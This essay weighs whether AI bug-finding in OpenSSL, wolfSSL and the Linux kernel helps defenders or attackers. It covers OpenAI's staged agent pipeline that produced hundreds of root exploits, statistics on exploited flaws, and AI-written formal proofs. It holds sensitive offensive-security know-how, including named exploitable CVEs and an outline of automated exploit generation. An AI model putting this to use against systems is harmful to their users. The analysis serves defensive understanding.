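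Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter in August. They expected more AI-assisted attacks in the following months, but argued that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They called this opportunity "the defenders' window". The AI companies among them have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell the models that defenders would use.

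### The case for defenders

The argument that these discoveries help defenders more depends on cryptographic libraries having a limited number of flaws, defenders finding them first, and fixes protecting everyone who installs them.

Any one version of a library has a finite number of flaws, so each repair leaves fewer for attackers, but new code adds more. Six of the eight flaws that OpenSSL published in November 2026 do not affect version 3.0, so they came from code written after that version's release in 2021. If developers add b flaws a year, and searchers remove a share r of the existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at b/r. With 20 new flaws a year and a removal rate of 25%, for example, it settles at 80. Doubling the removal rate halves that to 40, but the number cannot settle at zero while developers keep adding flaws.

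The number of vulnerabilities that can be found also depends on which model is searching. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes a large search of the Linux kernel, reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview likewise found flaws in wolfSSL that the company's regular testing with other models had missed. A library that current models have searched thoroughly may therefore still have flaws that later models will find.

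Defenders have their clearest advantage before a release. A commenter called Rontea on Schneier's post argues that defenders can build AI tools into development and fix flaws before the code reaches users. AISLE already does this for OpenSSL by checking proposed changes.

Defenders have a smaller head start with code already in use. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected companies and testers, but a useful search does not need the most expensive model. Chai's search for its more serious wolfSSL flaw cost $1.07, and anyone can download AISLE's nano-analyzer. Another commenter, Spellucci, points out that defenders gain a lot when attackers cannot read the source code. OpenSSL, wolfSSL and AWS-LC publish their source code, so their developers do not have that advantage.

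One repair can protect millions of computers, and attackers cannot undo that protection. But in 2026 OpenSSL took a median of 54 days to release a fix, and many products then needed their own updates.

### The case for attackers

The commenter Celos argues that AI bug-finding mainly benefits attackers, because the flaws defenders miss matter more than the ones they find, and attackers can keep varying their searches until one succeeds. Clive Robinson, commenting on the same post, adds that attackers can concentrate on one weak point while developers have to cover the whole program, usually with fewer resources.

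This is partly right, but a flaw helps an attacker only if the target uses the faulty code and the flaw gives the attacker something worth having. OpenSSL rated 40 of its 50 flaws from June to November 2026 as Low, often because an attack needs an unusual setting or a rarely used function.

Removing some flaws also helps defenders, even if others remain. Suppose a library has k flaws that only an attacker knows, and each has a probability q of being useful against a particular target. If the flaws are independent, the attacker's chance of having at least one useful flaw is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 1%, reducing the number of flaws from 50 to 25 lowers that chance from 39% to 22%. An attacker who will accept any target has much better odds, though, which supports Celos's argument.

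Attackers can also learn from repairs. A patch shows which lines were wrong, and the advisory usually explains why. For some Low-rated flaws, OpenSSL publishes the patch one to three weeks before the repaired version, so attackers can study it before most users can install it. AISLE says, in an announcement quoted by Schneier, that people quickly developed exploits for CVE-2025-15467, the High-rated flaw in CMS messages. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, and publishing one does not mean anyone has used it in an attack.

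Slow updating gives attackers more time. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, analysed 1,732 flaws from the US agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. The median time from publication to listing was 242 days. About 13% were listed by the day of publication and about a third within 30 days, but 45% took more than a year.

These figures probably overstate the delay, because CISA started the list in November 2021 and added many older flaws that attackers had already been using. The list also covers all kinds of software, and most of the attacks probably did not involve AI. Still, the figures suggest that a library flaw can remain useful to attackers long after a fix is available.

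### What independent discoveries reveal

Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so the best evidence of what they could find is how often researchers who do report flaws independently discover the same one. Of the 27 flaws in OpenSSL's advisories of 9 June and 25 August, 10 had been found by more than one party before the fix came out. The six reports of CVE-2026-28389, the missing check in CMS, came from at least four organizations.

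The rate varies a lot. Of November's eight flaws, only the AES-GCM-SIV forgery (CVE-2026-88823) has credited finders from more than one organization, with both France's cybersecurity agency and the Rochester Institute of Technology listed. These counts also combine the work of many searchers, so they overstate the chance that any one attacker will find a particular flaw. But they show that a flaw may not stay secret even if its finder and OpenSSL keep quiet.

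Overlap between searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For flaws, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers that two searchers find, m the number that both find, and N the total. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second searcher should find the same share of the first searcher's flaws as of all flaws:

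m / n₁ = n₂ / N

Rearranging gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one searcher finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together they have found 29 different flaws, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. An overlap of 4 would give 75 flaws, and an overlap of 8 would give about 38.

The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the library has 140 flaws, 40 easy and 100 hard. The first searcher finds 18 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, and the second finds 13 easy flaws and 2 hard ones. By chance, they should share about 18 × 13 / 40 = 5.85 of the easy flaws and almost none of the hard ones. The counts are again 20, 15 and about 6, so the formula still gives a total of 50, although about 111 flaws remain to be found.

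This problem could realistically affect AI searches. Anthropic notes that logic bugs are harder to find than most bugs. When searches share tools, their findings also overlap more without being more complete, which lowers the estimate further.

Other biases push the estimate up. Searchers who concentrate on different parts of a library will find few of the same flaws, even if little is left to find. Publication also reduces the overlap, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is public. For OpenSSL, nobody has published the lists of files searched or the rejected findings needed to correct for these biases, so an estimate based on who is credited with reporting its flaws would be unreliable.

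More overlap between the flaws that honest searchers and attackers find has mixed effects on security. An honest searcher is more likely to report a flaw that an attacker is keeping secret, which reduces the supply of secret flaws. But an attacker is also more likely to find a flaw that OpenSSL is still repairing. Faster repairs would reduce that risk and keep the benefit.

### Evidence from attacks

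Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptographic library, let anyone read parts of a server's memory. Within days of its disclosure in 2014, an attacker had used it to steal taxpayers' data from Canada's revenue agency. No similar attack appears to have involved a library flaw found with AI.

That absence is weak evidence, because attackers use very few published flaws. Heaton's *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"* (2026) counts 1,733 flaws with confirmed attacks among 400,837 published ones, or 0.43%. At that rate, the expected number of confirmed attacks among the 32 AI-found flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL would be 0.14, counting at most one per flaw. Even if AI had made attacks ten times as likely, there would be about a 25% chance of seeing none. Victims may also never learn which flaw an attacker used. A forged certificate, for instance, may leave no crash or other obvious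 trace.

Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. High severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws get attacked. In Heaton's data, patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would have meant patching 54,012 flaws and covering 36% of those with confirmed attacks. Patching every flaw with at least a 10% estimated probability of attack would have meant patching 17,217 and covering 74%. The comparison may overstate the second rule's advantage, since those estimates can rise after an attack becomes known. But it is another reason to doubt that the OpenSSL flaw with a score of 9.8 and an estimated probability of 0.007% is an emergency.

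AI has become much better at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws that the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the experiment resembles an attack that uses known flaws against people who have not updated. The exploits worked on the JavaScript engine, which is easier to attack than the whole browser.

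### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran a much larger search on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Using a model it had not yet released, it found 948 different flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and produced a working exploit and a patch for each. The model fees were $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

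The system worked in stages:

1. One group of agents chose the code to examine, about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines. They looked for security-sensitive code that ordinary users can reach.
2. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine. In 30 hours, they reproduced 1,724 of them (75%).
4. Exploit-writing agents took the most promising bugs and tested exploits on machines with a standard Linux distribution's protections turned on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave full control, which OpenAI traced to 948 different flaws.

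Security researchers then reviewed the exploits and patches. This was necessary because in an early run, 20 of the 200 exploits that the agents claimed were successful had used a previously unknown flaw instead of the one assigned. These accidental finds also suggest that the kernel still had many undiscovered flaws.

It is hard to say whether this result helps defenders or attackers more. OpenAI wrote a patch for each flaw and says that maintainers are moving quickly, but somebody still has to review, merge and distribute hundreds of changes. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. That may mean other people had already found them, or that developers were discussing OpenAI's reports in public. Either way, attackers could read the discussions too.

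The result carries over only partly to cryptographic libraries. OpenAI's agents had a clear test of success, which was whether an exploit gave an ordinary user full control. A flaw in a library may need its own test, such as whether the library accepts a particular forged message. An exploit for a memory error in OpenSSL also has to work inside a specific application, and applications differ in how they use the library and arrange their memory. OpenAI's attacks all targeted one kernel on similar machines, where the attacker could already run programs.

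The rates of discovery also differ greatly. OpenAI's agents found about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines of kernel code they examined, while sources credit AI with finding about one flaw per 180,000 lines in wolfSSL. Some of that difference probably comes from the searchers' effort and choice of code, so it does not show that wolfSSL is 60 times as secure. But it would be a mistake to expect hundreds of similar flaws in every cryptographic library.

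Cryptographic logic flaws, however, can be easier to exploit than memory errors. To forge a certificate using CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, an attacker needs only a short calculation with a public key and does not have to predict how the victim's memory is arranged. Finding such a flaw may take more effort than exploiting it.

According to the security company Bugcrowd, an AI system called Xint Code took about an hour and a single prompt to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code since 2017. The flaw, known as Copy Fail or CVE-2026-31431, is a logic error in the interface that gives programs access to the kernel's authenticated encryption. A short public exploit gives an ordinary user full control on several major Linux distributions. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* quotes a description of the exploit as "very stable and straightforward". One successful search is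 weak evidence of the average effort needed to find such a flaw, but failed searches matter little to attackers if another search succeeds.

### Do proofs change the balance?

If a proof excludes a whole class of flaws, defenders don't have to find each one before an attacker does. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the hardest part of writing proofs, so security may no longer depend on racing to patch.

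A project by Anthropic and the company Theorem is a large test of this idea. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

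Claude started with existing fuzz targets from OSS-Fuzz and proved that each compiled target exits normally on every input below a size limit. It wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

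| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 fuzz targets and the library code that they run | The rest of the 123 libraries |
| Property | No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion checks, and timing leaks |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Environment | Single-threaded, self-contained programs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | Multiple threads, shared libraries loaded at run time, and hardware faults |

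The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found. If a proof depends on a patch, users get the guarantee only if they run the patched code. Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove.

Proofs of this kind would miss many of the flaws described earlier. The ASN.1 flaw needs an element larger than 2 gigabytes, which is over the proofs' size limit. The cJSON flaw would be missed because the old target never supplied text without a final zero byte. A proof that the library never crashes would also miss wolfSSL's acceptance of forged certificates, unless the target included an assertion that the library must reject them.

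Other projects prove stronger properties or use more common processors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of the Signal messaging protocol in its unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, including that it authenticates the people communicating and that stealing current keys does not expose past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. Readers have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, but that is still a lot to check by hand.

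*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type in most servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Proofs about machine code don't require trusting the compiler.

Proofs still need the right specification, even when AI makes them easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proof work. They accept that AI-written formal models are very good at finding bugs, but say that a fully automated run does not establish that the original code is correct. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have little reason to play down its value. The errors in Cryspen's specifications support their point.

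Cost may also remain a problem for stronger properties. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that effort grows with the square of a program's length. Its reference is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 20 person-years. For a program of n lines and an AI speed-up of s, the estimate is

effort = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years

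For wolfSSL's 2 million lines and a tenfold speed-up, that gives 80,000 person-years, which is infeasible. But the estimate is based on a single system, and Anthropic's results suggest it is much too pessimistic for simpler properties such as the absence of crashes.

The same essay points out that everyone who uses a library benefits from a proof, while its maintainers bear most of the burden. A proof also has no effect if nobody uses the verified code. miTLS, a verified TLS library, had few users, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it. Proofs about existing machine code avoid that problem because users can keep the library they have.

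New features are a harder problem. QUIC accounts for 13 of the 50 flaws that OpenSSL published from June to November 2026, and the move to post-quantum algorithms will quickly add more new code. Developers can use AI to search this code for flaws and verify it with proofs before releasing it, which would give them an advantage they never had with older formats such as PKCS#7. Chaudhuri and colleagues' work covers Signal's post-quantum handshake, so proofs can keep up with at least some new protocols.

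But proofs about machine code apply only to the exact program they describe. If developers change the source, or a different compiler produces different instructions, someone has to check the proof and repair it if it no longer holds. For a library that changes as often as OpenSSL, that would be practical only if AI could do most of the work.
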